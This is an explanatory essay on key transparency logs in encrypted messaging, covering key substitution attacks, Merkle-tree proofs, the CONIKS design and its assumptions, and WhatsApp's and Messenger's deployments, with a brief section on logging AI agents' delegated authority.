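# Key transparency in encrypted messaging and what it shows about logging the authority of AI agents

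## Why messaging services log keys and not messages

Key transparency is a way to monitor the list of encryption keys that a messaging service gives its users. The service records every change to the list in a log that nobody can rewrite without leaving evidence, and users' apps check the log. The log contains keys but no messages. WhatsApp announced its version in April 2023, and Apple followed with one for iMessage later that year.

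### Keys and the directory that hands them out

End-to-end encryption means that a message leaves the sender's phone already scrambled and becomes readable again only on the recipient's. The services do this with pairs of keys. Each device generates two long numbers, a public key and a private key, related in such a way that only the holder of the private key can decrypt what somebody else has encrypted with the public one. The private key stays on the device. The public key is no secret, and its owner gives it to anyone who wants to write. (Real protocols derive fresh keys for each message from these long-term ones, which makes no difference to what follows.)

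Alice has Bob's phone number but not his public key, so her app gets the key from the key directory, a list on the service's own servers. *WhatsApp Key Transparency*, a set of slides by the WhatsApp engineers Lawlor and Lewi, shows the directory as a table with phone numbers in one column and public keys in the other. Each row is a binding, a statement that ties a name to something, in this case an account to its keys. When Alice first writes to Bob, her phone requests his row and encrypts the message with whatever key the service returns.

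A dishonest server can exploit that last step, in an attack called key substitution:

1. The operator generates a key pair of its own and puts the public half in Bob's row.
2. Alice's phone requests Bob's key and receives the operator's.
3. Alice writes "the spare key is under the blue pot", and her phone encrypts it with the planted key.
4. The server decrypts the message with the matching private key, stores a copy, encrypts the text again with Bob's real key and sends it on.
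5. Bob's phone decrypts it, and Bob reads exactly what Alice wrote.

To intercept Bob's replies, the operator plants a second key in Alice's row. The attack works without breaking the encryption. *Key Transparency Architecture* (McMillion, 2026), a working draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, calls the attack "extremely easy" for an operator because the messages already pass through its servers. The draft notes that if users simply trust the operator to pass keys on correctly, encryption protects them only against passive eavesdropping.

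This matters even if the operator is honest. In *CONIKS*, the academic design that later systems build on, Melara, Blankstein and colleagues (2015) worried about break-ins at the key servers and about governments pressuring the company, with or without a court order. Apple's *Advancing iMessage security* describes a key directory, including Apple's own, as "a single point of failure".

The attack changes one row of the key directory, so the directory is what services need to log. A log of message texts would not help detect the attack, since Bob receives exactly what Alice sent, and it would gather in one place everything the encryption is meant to hide.

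### Comparing codes by hand

The older remedy is manual verification, in which two people compare a code outside the messaging service. In WhatsApp, each contact has a security page with a QR code and a 60-digit number, which the app computes from both users' public keys. When Alice and Bob compare codes, each phone uses its owner's key and the key it holds for the other person. If somebody has planted a key, the two phones start from different inputs and produce different codes. Alice and Bob can scan the QR code when they meet or read the digits out over the phone. Sending the digits through the chat would not work, because a server that can read and re-encrypt their messages can also change the digits.

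Meta, which owns WhatsApp, considers comparing security codes one of the strongest checks available and still recommends it to users who would rather not rely on WhatsApp's servers for verification. But the number of comparisons grows quickly with group size, because every pair of people has its own code and a group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. A group of ten needs 45 comparisons. Meta's own example is a group of 100, which needs 4,950. At a minute each, these would take more than eighty hours.

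A new phone normally means a new key, so when one member of the 100-person group replaces a phone, 99 of the 4,950 comparisons have to be repeated. A new member adds 100 more. Meta reported in 2023 that keys change tens of thousands of times a minute across the whole service. Apple points out that a comparison confirms the keys of a particular set of devices at a particular moment, and the next sign-in on a new device undoes it. Comparisons also work only if people do them properly, which Melara and colleagues doubted after two decades of experience with encrypted email.

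### Hashes, trees and logs

The automated alternative uses hash functions. A hash function turns an input of any length into a short string of fixed length, which is 32 bytes for the function in WhatsApp's log. The same input always gives the same hash, while changing even one letter gives a completely different one. For a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share a hash. Two people can therefore check whether they have the same large file by comparing their 32-byte hashes.

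A Merkle tree applies this to a list. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, work through a tree with seven entries. Call the hashes of the first six entries a, b, c, d, e and f, and the hash of the seventh j. Writing H for the hash function, the tree joins them two at a time:

- g = H(a, b), h = H(c, d), i = H(e, f)
- k = H(g, h), l = H(i, j)
- root = H(k, l)

Changing any entry changes the root. A phone that has the root can check whether the fourth entry is in the list. The server sends the entry and an inclusion proof made up of three hashes, c, g and l. The phone hashes the entry to get d, hashes c and d together to get h, hashes g and h together to get k, and then hashes k and l together. If the result equals the root, the entry is in the list. Doubling the list adds one hash to the proof, so a balanced tree with four billion entries needs a proof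 of about 32 hashes.

The same tree can show that a list is append-only, meaning it has only grown. When the list held just the first four entries, the tree's root was k. Someone who saved k and now sees the root for seven entries needs one hash from the server, l. If hashing k and l together gives the new root, the first four entries are still there, unchanged and in the same order. This makes the log tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof. The operator can still delete or edit an old entry, but the check will then fail for anyone who kept an earlier root.

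The operator also signs each root, which commits it to the whole list as it stood at that moment. If it ever signs two conflicting roots for the same moment, together they prove misconduct, and the operator cannot deny having signed them.

If the key directory is in such a log, the dishonest operator has two options. It can enter the planted key openly, but then Bob's phone will find a key it never made when it looks up Bob's row. Or it can keep one version of the log for Alice and another for Bob. Each phone accepts a new root only if it extends the last one it accepted, so the operator has to keep the two versions apart permanently, and a single comparison between a phone on each side exposes it. The log doesn't prevent the attack, and the operator may well have Alice's first message before any check runs. But the operator has to leave evidence that can be found if somebody looks for it.

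This idea came from the web. Several hundred companies, called certificate authorities, issue the certificates that bind a website's domain name to a public key, and any of them can issue one for any domain. In August 2011, an article in Communications of the ACM recounts, attackers used a false certificate for google.com against users in Iran. The certificate came from DigiNotar, a Dutch authority that had known of a breach in its systems for over a month, and later analysis found at least 531 fraudulent certificates. Google responded with Certificate Transparency, under which authorities submit their certificates to public append-only logs and domain owners watch for any they didn't order. According to transparency.dev, Chrome accepts a certificate only if it is in such a log. In 2014, Laurie's *Certificate Transparency* listed messaging identities and their keys among the further uses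 of the method, but the web version did not suit messaging. It makes every name public, which is harmless for websites that want visitors but would expose a messaging service's list of customers. It also requires the owner of a name to scan the entire log or find a monitoring firm to do it, and Melara and colleagues could not see who would do that free of charge for ordinary people. Messaging needed a log that let a phone look up one entry without revealing anything about the others.

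### What the log holds and what it leaves out

A key log entry needs to contain very little, as WhatsApp's log illustrates. According to WhatsApp (2023), each entry is a hash of data about one account's public identity key, the long-term key that the app generates at installation. The entry does not include the phone number. Instead, the operator runs the phone number, the key's version number and a marker for whether that version is the latest through a verifiable random function, and the output determines the entry's position in the tree. Only the holder of a secret key can compute this function, but others can check the result. An outsider who downloads the public audit files sees random-looking strings at random-looking positions.

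A key log still reveals some information. In the design that McMillion describes, an auditor (an outside party that checks how the log grows) learns how many changes there were, in what order and roughly when. It cannot read the names or keys, or tell a new account from an old one with a new phone. The operator can also add fake entries to disguise how busy the service is. When a WhatsApp user closes an account, the company erases the key data, but by design the log still shows that some key once existed at that position.

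The log does not contain message texts, private keys, recipients, group memberships or the times when messages were sent. A thief who stole the whole directory, including phone numbers, could not use it to decrypt any messages or work out who talks to whom.

The operator itself can learn a good deal by other means. It delivers the messages, and *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp* (Gegenhuber, Frenzel and colleagues, 2025) notes that common designs for encrypted messaging let an operator work out who knows whom from the pattern of deliveries. Requests to the directory are revealing too, since a phone that fetches Bob's key is probably about to send Bob a message. The Intercept's *Apple Logs Your iMessage Contacts and May Share Them With Police* (2016) reported that Apple kept records of such requests and could hand them to police under a court order. Apple replied that the records held no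 conversations and did not prove that any had taken place. Checking the log gives the operator more information, because in the procedure WhatsApp set out in 2023, a phone verifying a contact sends the server the contact's number and its own user's identifier.

Outsiders have also found accounts without using the log. Between December 2024 and April 2025, Gegenhuber and colleagues tested phone numbers against WhatsApp's contact discovery, the feature that tells users which people in their address book have an account. At 7,000 numbers a second, they confirmed 3.5 billion accounts and collected public keys for most of them. WhatsApp has since added the missing rate limit. Hiding the names in a log protects them only from people who read the log.

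### The same question about AI agents

Laurie and colleagues remark that their mechanism could log any kind of data, given a rule for what to admit. One candidate is the authority of AI agents, programs that place orders, move money or sign up for services on somebody's behalf. A dental practice might, for example, let an agent buy supplies from two named wholesalers, up to €400 an order, until the end of March. This permission is a grant, which ties a principal (the practice) to the agent's key and to a stated scope and duration. A wholesaler that receives an order from the agent is the relying party, and has to decide whether the permission is real, much like Alice when a server sends her a key labelled as Bob's. A log of grants would record who authorised which agent to do what, but not what the agent then did. Would it help the wholesaler and the practice as a log of keys helps Alice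 and Bob?

Nobody built or tested key transparency with agents in mind, so the evidence from messaging applies to them only indirectly. Protocol analysis shows what a cheating operator can do without detection, on stated assumptions about who checks and who colludes. Deployment records show whether a company can run such a log for billions of accounts, and which checks it postpones when it tries. An auditor can confirm that the log grew only by permitted changes, but will pass a false binding that the operator entered in the ordinary way. If a grant that the practice never made appears in the log, someone at the practice has to notice it and understand what it means. The nearest evidence on whether people would do so comes from studies in which researchers asked ordinary users to verify keys.

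## What the CONIKS design guarantees, and on what assumptions

In August 2015, Melara and colleagues presented CONIKS, a design for a log of messaging keys that lets each phone check its own entry without reading the rest. Their paper provides theoretical evidence: it sets out a protocol, calculates the odds of catching a cheating operator and measures a prototype. It reports no user trial, and the prototype chat program could not yet handle a change of key.

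### One place for each name

Certificate logs list their entries in order of arrival. Alice's phone could confirm that her key is in such a list, but it would have to read the whole list to rule out a second entry under her name. CONIKS gives each name one fixed position. The operator converts the name into a string of bits, called the index, which defines a path through a Merkle prefix tree. At each fork, 0 means left and 1 means right. An entry sits at the first point where no other index shares its path. For example, if only one index starts with 1, its entry sits one step below the root. Alice's entry can only be on Alice's path, so a proof that covers that path is enough to establish what the directory holds for her.

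Each type of node has its own hash formula, in which ‖ joins values end to end:

- interior node = H(left child ‖ right child)
- leaf = H(leaf tag ‖ tree nonce ‖ index ‖ depth ‖ commitment)
- empty node = H(empty tag ‖ tree nonce ‖ prefix ‖ depth)

The tags are constants that prevent anyone from passing off a leaf as an empty node. The depth is the number of steps from the root, and the tree nonce is a number that the operator picks for the whole tree. Because the location and the nonce go into the hash, an attacker searching for two inputs with the same hash has to target one location in one tree and can't reuse the same guesses against millions of entries.

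A plain hash of the username would make a poor index. Every inclusion proof gives away a little about neighbouring paths, and an outsider could hash a long list of likely names to see which of them would land there. CONIKS uses this formula:

- index = H(VUF(username))

VUF stands for verifiable unpredictable function, a close relative of the function in WhatsApp's log. The operator attaches a proof to each output. The function must give exactly one output per name. If it could give two, the operator could file "alice" in two places, with her real key in one and a planted key in the other, and have a valid proof for each.

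The commitment in the leaf is a hash of the name, the keys and a random number. The operator opens it by revealing all three, and cannot open it to any other values. Until the operator reveals the random number, someone who already has Alice's public key cannot test whether a given leaf contains it.

These parts are easy to get wrong. Two other cryptographers found a security error that Melara and colleagues had carried over from an earlier scheme into their verifiable function, and the team later corrected it. In *GSoC* (2016), a March message to the Tor project's developers, Melara acknowledged that the reference code still computed the index from a plain hash of the username.

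At each epoch the operator signs the root together with some other data:

- signed root = Sign(epoch ‖ previous epoch ‖ root ‖ H(previous signed root) ‖ policies)

The policies include the public key for checking indexes and can include the time the next epoch is due. The hash of the previous signed root links the epochs into a chain, so each signed root commits to every earlier one.

### From registration to audit

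To register, Alice's phone generates a key pair and sends the public key to the operator with her username. The operator can add the key to the tree only at the next epoch, perhaps an hour away, but Alice wants to start messaging right away. If the username is free, the operator therefore returns a temporary binding, which is its signature over the latest signed root, her index and her key. The binding is a promise to include the key at the next epoch, and Alice's phone checks that the operator keeps it. CONIKS's *Research*, which lists the project's open problems, acknowledges that such promises do not prevent equivocation. *EthIKS*, a 2016 paper by CONIKS co-author Bonneau, reports that Google and Yahoo dropped temporary bindings when they adapted CONIKS for encrypted email, and published new epochs more often instead.

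When Bob wants to write to Alice, his phone runs a contact check. It requests her key and receives it with the proof of her index, the opening of the commitment, the hashes along her path and the current signed root. It recomputes the root from the other items and compares the result with the signed one.

Alice's phone does the same lookup for Alice at every epoch, which is called owner monitoring. As part of this, the phone compares the key in the directory with the key it generated, which Bob's phone cannot do.

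Users still need a way to check that they all see the same directory, so Melara and colleagues proposed that messaging operators audit one another. At each epoch, an operator sends its signed root to the others, which check the signature and the link to the previous root. An auditor stores less than a kilobyte for each operator and never sees the directory's contents. Bob's phone picks a few auditors at random, asks each for the latest signed root it has for Bob's service, and compares the answers with the root the service gave the phone.

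### A swapped key in a three-bit tree

Suppose a service has three users and three-bit indexes (real ones have 256 bits). Alice's index is 010, Bob's is 011 and Carol's is 110.

```
root
├── 0
│   ├── 00   (empty)
│   └── 01
│       ├── 010   Alice
│       └── 011   Bob
└── 1   Carol (110)
```

Writing h with a path for the hash of each node, the operator computes:

- h01 = H(h010 ‖ h011)
- h0 = H(h00 ‖ h01)
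- root = H(h0 ‖ h1)

To check Alice's key, Bob's phone needs her opened leaf and the hashes h011, h00 and h1. The tree can also prove that someone has no entry. If Bob asks for Dave, whose index would be 100, the operator returns Carol's leaf, which sits at 1 and contains the index 110. This proves that Dave has no entry, because otherwise Carol's leaf would have to be further down.

At epoch 8 the operator puts its own key in Alice's leaf. This changes h010, h01, h0 and the root, and the operator signs the new root and sends it to everyone. Bob's phone looks Alice up, finds that the hashes match the signed root and accepts the planted key. Bob's and Carol's phones also check their own users' keys and find them in place. The auditors see a validly signed root that links correctly to epoch 7. Only Alice's phone finds anything wrong, because her leaf now opens to a key that it never generated.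 It alerts her, up to an hour after Bob first used the planted key.

The operator can keep Alice's phone from detecting the planted key only by equivocating. It builds two trees for epoch 8, one with Alice's key and one with the planted key, signs both roots, and sends the first to Alice and the second to Bob. Both roots contain the correct hash of epoch 7, so they pass every check that a phone can do by itself. At epoch 9, each phone checks that the new root links to the version of epoch 8 it received. No single root can pass both checks, so the operator has to maintain two chains from then on and keep track of which users are on each. If Bob's phone compares its root with that of an auditor that received Alice's version, it will find two different roots for the same epoch, both signed by the operator.

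| Check | Planted key in a single log | Two versions of the log |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's contact check | Passes | Passes |
| Alice's owner monitoring | Finds an unknown key | Passes |
| An auditor's check of the chain | Passes | Passes on either version |
| Comparison of signed roots | Roots match | Roots conflict, if the two parties saw different versions |

### Why a phone cannot skip an epoch

The operator might also plant the key at epoch 8 and restore Alice's own key at epoch 9. The chain of signed roots does not protect against this, because it proves only the order of the roots, not whether each tree kept the contents of the previous one. *Secure Logging Schemes and Certificate Transparency* (Dowling, Günther and colleagues, 2016) fits CONIKS and Certificate Transparency into one formal model and finds that they differ in this respect. Certificate Transparency has a short proof that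 a log is append-only, whereas CONIKS needs two separate inclusion proofs to show that a key was present at two epochs. If Alice's phone has been off for a week, it has 168 hourly epochs to check, and an auditor that holds only signed roots cannot check them for it.

*SoK* (2023), a survey of transparency logs, describes one remedy, which is to use a prefix tree for lookups and a second tree, ordered by time, to prove that nobody has removed anything. Google and Yahoo tried something simpler, according to Bonneau's mailing-list post *Two possible approaches to key transparency* (2016). They added a counter to each leaf, so a phone that had been offline for a week only had to check that the counter had not gone up. But an operator could change the entry without raising the counter, so outside auditors would have to check that the counter went up whenever the entry changed. Bonneau describes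 a choice between having phones check every version, which uses more bandwidth or forces slow updates, and trusting outside parties to check how the operator maintains the tree.

CONIKS reduces auditors' work by requiring every user's phone to come online and check every epoch. *OPTIKS* (Len, Chase and colleagues, 2024) compared it with SEEMless and Parakeet, the later designs behind WhatsApp's log, and found that CONIKS auditors have the least to do, a constant amount per epoch however many keys change.

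### Consistency without correctness

These mechanisms prove consistency. In their conference slides, Melara and colleagues define this to mean that Alice's key today is the key she had yesterday, and that the key she sees is the key everyone else sees. (Alice may still change her key herself.) Hashes cannot prove correctness, which means that the person Bob has in mind controls the key filed under "alice". If a stranger registers the name alice.smith before Alice Smith does, the stranger's phone will monitor the stranger's key, every check will succeed, and Bob will write to the wrong person. To rule this out, Bob would have to contact the real Alice outside the service, a step that CONIKS was meant to make unnecessary.

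If a name belongs to Alice, the design relies on her software to check that the key listed for it is correct, since her phone knows which keys it generated. Bob therefore has to trust that her phone is checking. Bonneau points out that a CONIKS app is supposed to ignore changes in a contact's key, on the assumption that the contact's own app will object if necessary. That works badly if Alice has stopped using the service and her phone no longer checks anything. Len and colleagues treat this as a gap in the earlier designs, and their system keeps a separate, permanent tree of closed accounts so that an operator cannot secretly reopen one with a new key.

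### Lost phones and proof of a swap

If Alice loses her phone, and her private key with it, she can't sign a message approving a new key. CONIKS offers two ways of handling this, and they leave very different evidence when an operator cheats.

With a default account, Alice proves who she is with a password or some other fallback, and the operator enters her new key without a signature from the old one. Nobody else can distinguish this from an operator planting a key and claiming that Alice asked for it. Alice's phone will detect a planted key and she can complain in public, but the operator can reply that somebody with her password requested the change, and neither side can prove its case.

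A strict account accepts a new key only if the old key has signed the change. The operator cannot produce that signature, so other people's apps reject any key it plants. Alice can also show a third party the signed root and the entry with no valid signature, which is much stronger evidence than her word alone. But if she loses the only key that can sign a change, she loses the username for good. The paper suggests the operator could then mark the name as permanently closed, so a thief who later recovers the old key cannot take over her identity.

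The strict option has a weakness because the setting is a flag in Alice's directory entry. An operator could clear the flag and swap the key in one step. Alice's phone would detect the change, and so would the phone of a contact who had saved her earlier entry, but someone looking her up for the first time would see what appears to be an ordinary default account.

Two conflicting signed roots prove equivocation whatever Alice's settings. But if she uses the default settings, the operator can openly change her entry for everyone and say that she asked for it, leaving no proof of the attack. The operator doesn't have to remove her real key, because many services let people register several devices and, as Bonneau notes, an interception key can look like one more of them. Strict users can avoid this by having an existing device sign each new one, but this requires a manual pairing step that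 many people find difficult.

### What the checks cost

Melara and colleagues estimated the overhead for a service with 2³² users (about 4.3 billion) and hourly epochs. They assumed that 1% of users change or add keys each day, which is roughly 2²¹ changes per epoch.

Indexes are spread at random, which keeps the tree balanced, so an inclusion proof for 2³² entries needs about 32 hashes. The paper's formula adds one more. At 32 bytes a hash:

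- hashes along the path: 32 × (32 + 1) = 1,056 bytes
- proof of the index: 96 bytes
- signature on the root: 64 bytes
- total for one lookup: 1,216 bytes

This is about the size of 200 words of plain text. On a laptop, the researchers' software took 159 millionths of a second to verify a path from a 10-million-user tree and about another 400 to check the signature.

Monitoring takes less data per epoch because the phone already has most of its path from the hour before. If 2²¹ random entries change, about 21 hashes on a given path change with them. The phone then downloads 21 × 32 + 64 = 736 bytes an hour, or about 17.6 kB a day (the figure in the paper's table; its text gives 19.1 kB). This saving assumes that the operator keeps the same tree nonce between epochs. A fresh nonce each epoch protects better against collision searches, but it changes every node in the tree, so the phone would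 have to download the full path every hour, about 27 kB a day. Either amount is trivial for a modern phone. Auditing one operator takes 104 bytes an epoch for a signature, a root and a timestamp, or 2.5 kB a day.

To test the server, the researchers added 1,000 entries to a tree with 10 million users, which took an average of 2.6 seconds over ten runs on one ordinary server of the time. The paper describes 1,000 entries as about three times the load of an epoch, but 1% of 10 million users a day is nearly 4,200 changes an hour. Those would still take only around eleven seconds. At the same speed, a single machine would need an hour and a half to process the two million hourly changes of the four-billion-user service, which is longer than the epoch. Melara and colleagues expected the work to divide almost perfectly among several machines, but they didn't test this.

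Hourly epochs keep the amount of monitoring data each phone handles low, but they also give an attacker up to an hour before any phone could detect the attack. With one-second epochs, the same monitoring formula gives about 30 MB a day per user, most of it to confirm that nothing has changed.

### The odds of catching two versions

An appendix to the CONIKS paper calculates how many auditors a phone should ask to detect an operator that shows one root to Alice and another to Bob. If the operator sends Alice's root to every auditor, Bob's phone discovers the conflict the first time it asks one. The operator is less likely to be caught if it sends Alice's root to a fraction *f* of the auditors and Bob's to the rest.

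Alice and Bob each ask *k* randomly chosen auditors. If a fraction *f* of the auditors have Alice's version and the rest have Bob's, Alice misses the attack with probability *f*ᵏ and Bob misses it with probability (1 − *f*)ᵏ. Both miss it with probability (*f*(1 − *f*))ᵏ, which is largest, at (1/4)ᵏ, when the operator splits the auditors evenly. Even then, if each asks five auditors, the chance that at least one of them detects the attack is about 99.9%.

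Some auditors may collude with the operator and give each phone an answer that matches the version it has. If a fraction *p* of them collude, the chance of missing the attack rises to ((1 + *p*)/2)²ᵏ. If each phone asks five questions (*k* = 5), the phones still detect the attack with 99.7% probability when a tenth of the auditors collude, 94% when half do, and 40% when nine in ten do.

These figures understate the chance of detection in one respect, since they count only checks by Alice and Bob. With an even split and honest auditors, any other user whose phone asks five auditors has a 97% chance of finding a conflicting root, so an operator that chooses the split to evade Alice and Bob is likely to be caught by other users. But the calculation assumes a large pool of independent auditors, and that the operator cannot predict which ones a phone will ask. If a service has only one auditor,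 whether Alice and Bob catch the attack depends entirely on whether that auditor is honest, however many times they ask it.

It was never clear who would serve as auditors. In *GSoC*, Melara called mutual auditing by operators the "ideal deployment" but expected that in practice auditors would mostly be separate organisations. Bonneau wrote of trust in an "unspecified third-party". Researchers are still looking for other ways to prevent forks, and *Fortress* (2026) proposes a log that relies on who is connected to whom in the social graph.

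### Where the assumptions could fail

All the checks run in an app, and CONIKS assumes that the app runs them correctly. The paper leaves compromised devices out of scope. The company that runs a messaging service usually writes its app too, and a company willing to insert a false key might also ship an update that skips the check. The log cannot detect such an update, so someone would have to inspect the app to find it.

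An honest app also needs a reasonably accurate clock, to tell when an epoch is overdue, and safe storage for the results of earlier checks. A new phone has no earlier results. Every phone must also have the operator's genuine signing key, which CONIKS leaves to a separate system, because two conflicting roots prove that the operator cheated only if people agree that the operator signed both.

Even when everything on the phone works, CONIKS detects attacks but does not prevent them. Melara and colleagues assume that detection is enough to deter operators, because operators have reputations to protect, but they say that CONIKS cannot deter an operator willing to attack its users openly. Stanford University teaches the same reasoning in a course on transparency logs, that users who catch misbehaviour will warn others and the provider will lose their trust. This is a claim about markets, and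 I do not expect it to hold everywhere.

It is plausible for a company whose customers can easily switch to a rival, but much less so for a government-run messenger that people have to use.

A government can also order a reputable company to cheat, and users would see the same evidence as if the company had chosen to attack them. Melara and colleagues suggest that the log might help a company resist such an order, because complying would leave public evidence and damage its business, but they add that legal experts disagree about whether that argument works.

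Finally, the phone must be able to raise the alarm without the operator blocking it. If the operator also controls Alice's internet connection, her phone may be unable to reach any auditor. In that case, the paper suggests that she copy the evidence off the device and send it by post. An operator can also stop answering, which looks the same as an ordinary breakdown. CONIKS lets the operator announce in advance when the next epoch is due, but each app still has to decide how long to wait before treating silence as suspicious. Phones could send conflicting roots to other operators, or users could post them on social media, but the paper leaves the procedure for spreading one phone's discovery to everyone else to future work.

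### Why the services hesitated

Between November 2014 and October 2015, the researchers discussed the design with engineers at Google, Yahoo, Apple and Open Whisper Systems, then the developer of Signal. Melara described the engineers' concerns in a 2016 Freedom to Tinker post, *Why Making Johnny's Key Management Transparent is So Challenging*.

Mutual auditing suited email, where providers already exchange messages and could agree on a common format. iMessage and Signal are closed services with no such partners, so each would have to find outside auditors that both the company and its users trusted.

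The engineers also worried about being blamed for accidents. The operator signs everything it publishes, so two conflicting roots are evidence against the operator whether the cause was a hacker, a software fault or a single dishonest employee. CONIKS cannot tell these causes apart and has no procedure for recovering afterwards. Users might leave for a competitor that had no log and therefore had never published an inconsistency.

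The researchers had already changed the design because of lost keys. Every account was strict in an early version, and they added the default account after engineers asked for a more user-friendly option. The engineers still wanted a recovery method that would clearly show who had started the recovery. Some also felt that detecting an attack afterwards was not enough, however strong the proof.

Melara considered warnings the biggest obstacle. The app has to alert Alice when an unfamiliar key appears under her name, but adding a tablet or reinstalling the app also triggers the alert. A badly set clock can make two honest roots seem to conflict. People are known to ignore security warnings, and most of these would be false alarms. With a default account there is no hard evidence of who changed the key, so Alice would have to remember whether she had changed anything herself and realise that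 it mattered.

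## How WhatsApp and Messenger put key transparency into service

WhatsApp announced its log, the Auditable Key Directory, in April 2023, eight years after CONIKS. The log covers every account, on any phone and any version of the app. Meta extended the same system to Messenger in November 2025. One outside company audits it, and anyone else can do so by downloading the proofs, whereas Melara and colleagues had proposed that operators audit one another. The many false alarms that Melara worried about have not occurred, mainly because the app runs its check only when a user opens a particular screen.

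### What SEEMless and Parakeet changed

In CONIKS, a new key replaces the old one in its owner's leaf, so Alice's phone has to check every epoch. *SEEMless* (Chase, Deshpande and colleagues, 2019) removed the need for this. In the form that WhatsApp uses, each version of a key has its own leaf, and the old leaves stay in the tree. A leaf's position depends partly on the version number, so versions 3 and 4 of Bob's key are in unrelated places. A phone that has been off for a month can request all the versions at once and compare them with the keys it generated.

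The saving depends on the old leaves staying in the tree. Bob's phone can't tell from today's root whether the operator removed version 4 last Tuesday, so somebody has to compare each tree with the next. Fischer, Keil and colleagues point out that SEEMless, unlike CONIKS, therefore needs a trusted outside auditor. Their paper, *If You Want to Encrypt It Really, Really Hardcore* (2025), is an interview study that also describes how WhatsApp's check works.

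That auditor processes far more data than a CONIKS auditor, who handles 104 bytes per epoch. Lawlor and Lewi put WhatsApp's proof that one epoch extends the last at about 200 MB, because it has to cover every changed leaf and the hashes around it. A new epoch every five minutes means 288 proofs, or about 58 GB, a day. No phone could keep up with that, so users rely on others to check the proofs, and only one of those auditors needs to be honest.

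Parakeet, a 2023 design meant for billions of users, lets the operator purge old keys that are no longer in use, because a log that keeps every version grows forever. With this process, called compaction, a key's owner has to check old entries before they are purged and trust the operator to purge only what the rules allow.

Parakeet also changes how phones guard against equivocation. In CONIKS, a phone asks several randomly chosen auditors which root they have seen. In Parakeet, outside witnesses sign the root, and the phone checks their signatures. The phone doesn't need to contact anyone else, but it has to trust the witnesses to sign only one root per epoch.

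WhatsApp has one witness, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, which WhatsApp chose itself. Fischer and colleagues add that if Cloudflare's service goes down, every check fails, even without an attack.

### One key change, from phone to log

Meta published the software as an open-source library, *akd*, which Au, Chernyak and colleagues describe as based on SEEMless with ideas from Parakeet. The WhatsApp white paper of August 2023 explains how the company runs it.

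1. At 10:02 Bob installs WhatsApp. The app generates a new identity key and uploads the public half. The server stores it in the ordinary key directory, where Alice's phone can fetch it, and puts a copy in a publish queue.
2. At 10:05 a program called the sequencer empties the queue, as it does every five minutes. It adds Bob's key to the tree along with all the others that were waiting. The new root and its number make up the next epoch.
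3. The system computes an audit proof that the new tree only adds to the old one, and uploads the proof to public storage at Amazon. The storage settings prevent anyone from changing or deleting the file for five years.
4. The sequencer signs the root with a private key that no other part of the system can use.
5. At 10:20 Alice opens Bob's contact page. Her phone sends the server the key it holds for Bob and receives an inclusion proof. It recomputes the root, confirms that the proof is for the same key, and checks the signature against a public key built into the app. It also checks Alice's own key.

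The signature in step 4 stops an intruder elsewhere in WhatsApp's system from passing off a false root, but it doesn't stop WhatsApp from signing two roots itself. To address this, WhatsApp sends Cloudflare each epoch's number with the previous and new roots, and Cloudflare adds a timestamp and a second signature (Meunier and Galicer, *Cloudflare helps verify the security of end-to-end encrypted messages*, 2024).

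Alice's app then shows one of three results. If the check succeeds, it reports the chat as verified. If Bob's key or her own is still in the queue, the result is "pending" and she should try again later. If enough time has passed and the log holds a different key or none, the check has failed, and she and Bob should compare codes by hand.

Bob's key goes into use before it is logged, so for a few minutes Alice may be writing to a key that no log entry covers. CONIKS filled this gap with temporary bindings, but WhatsApp's white paper describes nothing similar. The server replies that the key is pending, without proof, and a dishonest server could say the same about a planted key for as long as the app lets a key stay pending. The white paper doesn't specify that limit. WhatsApp has since narrowed the gap, and by the time of Fischer and colleagues' study it was publishing an epoch every minute.

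The queue exists because each epoch builds on the one before, so only one program can write to the tree at a time. According to Meta, a single processor that handled changes one by one would fall behind with any database. Handling changes in a batch takes less computation because they share most of their paths near the top of the tree, and the sequencer recomputes those hashes only once. Lawlor and Lewi's team tests changes to the sequencer by replaying real traffic on a copy of the live database. This caution is needed because nobody can quietly correct a mistake in an append-only log.

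### How much the logs hold

Meta reports tens of thousands of key changes a minute, which is close to the roughly 35,000 that Melara and colleagues had planned for. That is between 14 million and 144 million changes a day among WhatsApp's users, whom The Outlier (2024) counts at about 2 billion.

The size of the audit proofs suggests a figure towards the middle of that range. At roughly a kilobyte of hashes per change, 200 MB of proofs would cover 200,000 changes in five minutes, or 40,000 a minute. This estimate is rough because neighbouring changes share hashes and one new key may alter more than one leaf.

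A log of messages would be much larger. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on an earnings call in autumn 2020 that WhatsApp was delivering about 100 billion messages a day, as NDTV reported. The Outlier gave the same number in July 2024, possibly repeating the old one. Dividing it by the daily key changes gives:

- at 10,000 changes a minute: 100 billion ÷ 14.4 million ≈ 6,900 messages per change
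- at 100,000 changes a minute: 100 billion ÷ 144 million ≈ 690 messages per change

So a log of messages would have between 700 and 7,000 times as many entries as a log of bindings. The two counts are about three years apart, and the ratio is higher if message traffic has grown faster than key changes since 2020. The ratio doesn't measure the difference in storage, because each entry in the tree also needs hashes above it.

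Messenger's log grows faster than WhatsApp's. When it launched, Meta reported an epoch about every two minutes, each with hundreds of thousands of new keys. Even 100,000 keys per epoch would add 72 million entries a day, or about a billion every two weeks. That daily rate is five times the lowest estimate for WhatsApp, though Messenger has about half as many users.

The difference comes from what each service logs. WhatsApp's log holds the identity key of an account's primary device, the phone that registered it, while Messenger's holds a key for every device on which someone has logged in. Messenger's keys change often, so Meta's engineers had to shorten the lookup proofs. They also used two years of experience with WhatsApp to make the system recover better from outages and long delays in adding keys.

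Key transparency still helps only to a limited extent in large groups, which Meta itself gives as an example of where comparing codes is impractical. Messenger's check covers only one-on-one chats. On WhatsApp, a member of a 100-person group can check the other 99 members without arranging anything with them, but has to open each person's contact page.

### What the app left to its users

Fischer and colleagues used the August 2024 Android version in their interviews and described the feature as it stood up to February 2025. The app did less than the published designs allow: it ran the check only on Android, and only when a user opened the encryption screen. It also had no key history check, which lets users see every key the log has ever listed under their own name. WhatsApp had stated in its white paper in 2023 that this check was "not yet enabled" and that it aimed to add it later.

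The app also did not notify users when a contact's key changed unless they had turned on security notifications in the settings. With notifications off, Alice could verify Bob's key on Monday and not know on Tuesday that it had changed and she needed to verify the new one.

An undated update to Meta's 2023 post says the feature is "now fully available on WhatsApp for Android and iOS", which closes the iPhone gap. Users still have to start the check themselves. WhatsApp's help page *About end-to-end encryption* tells them to open the chat, tap the contact's name and then tap Encryption. WABetaInfo, a site that follows WhatsApp's releases, described the same procedure in June 2026.

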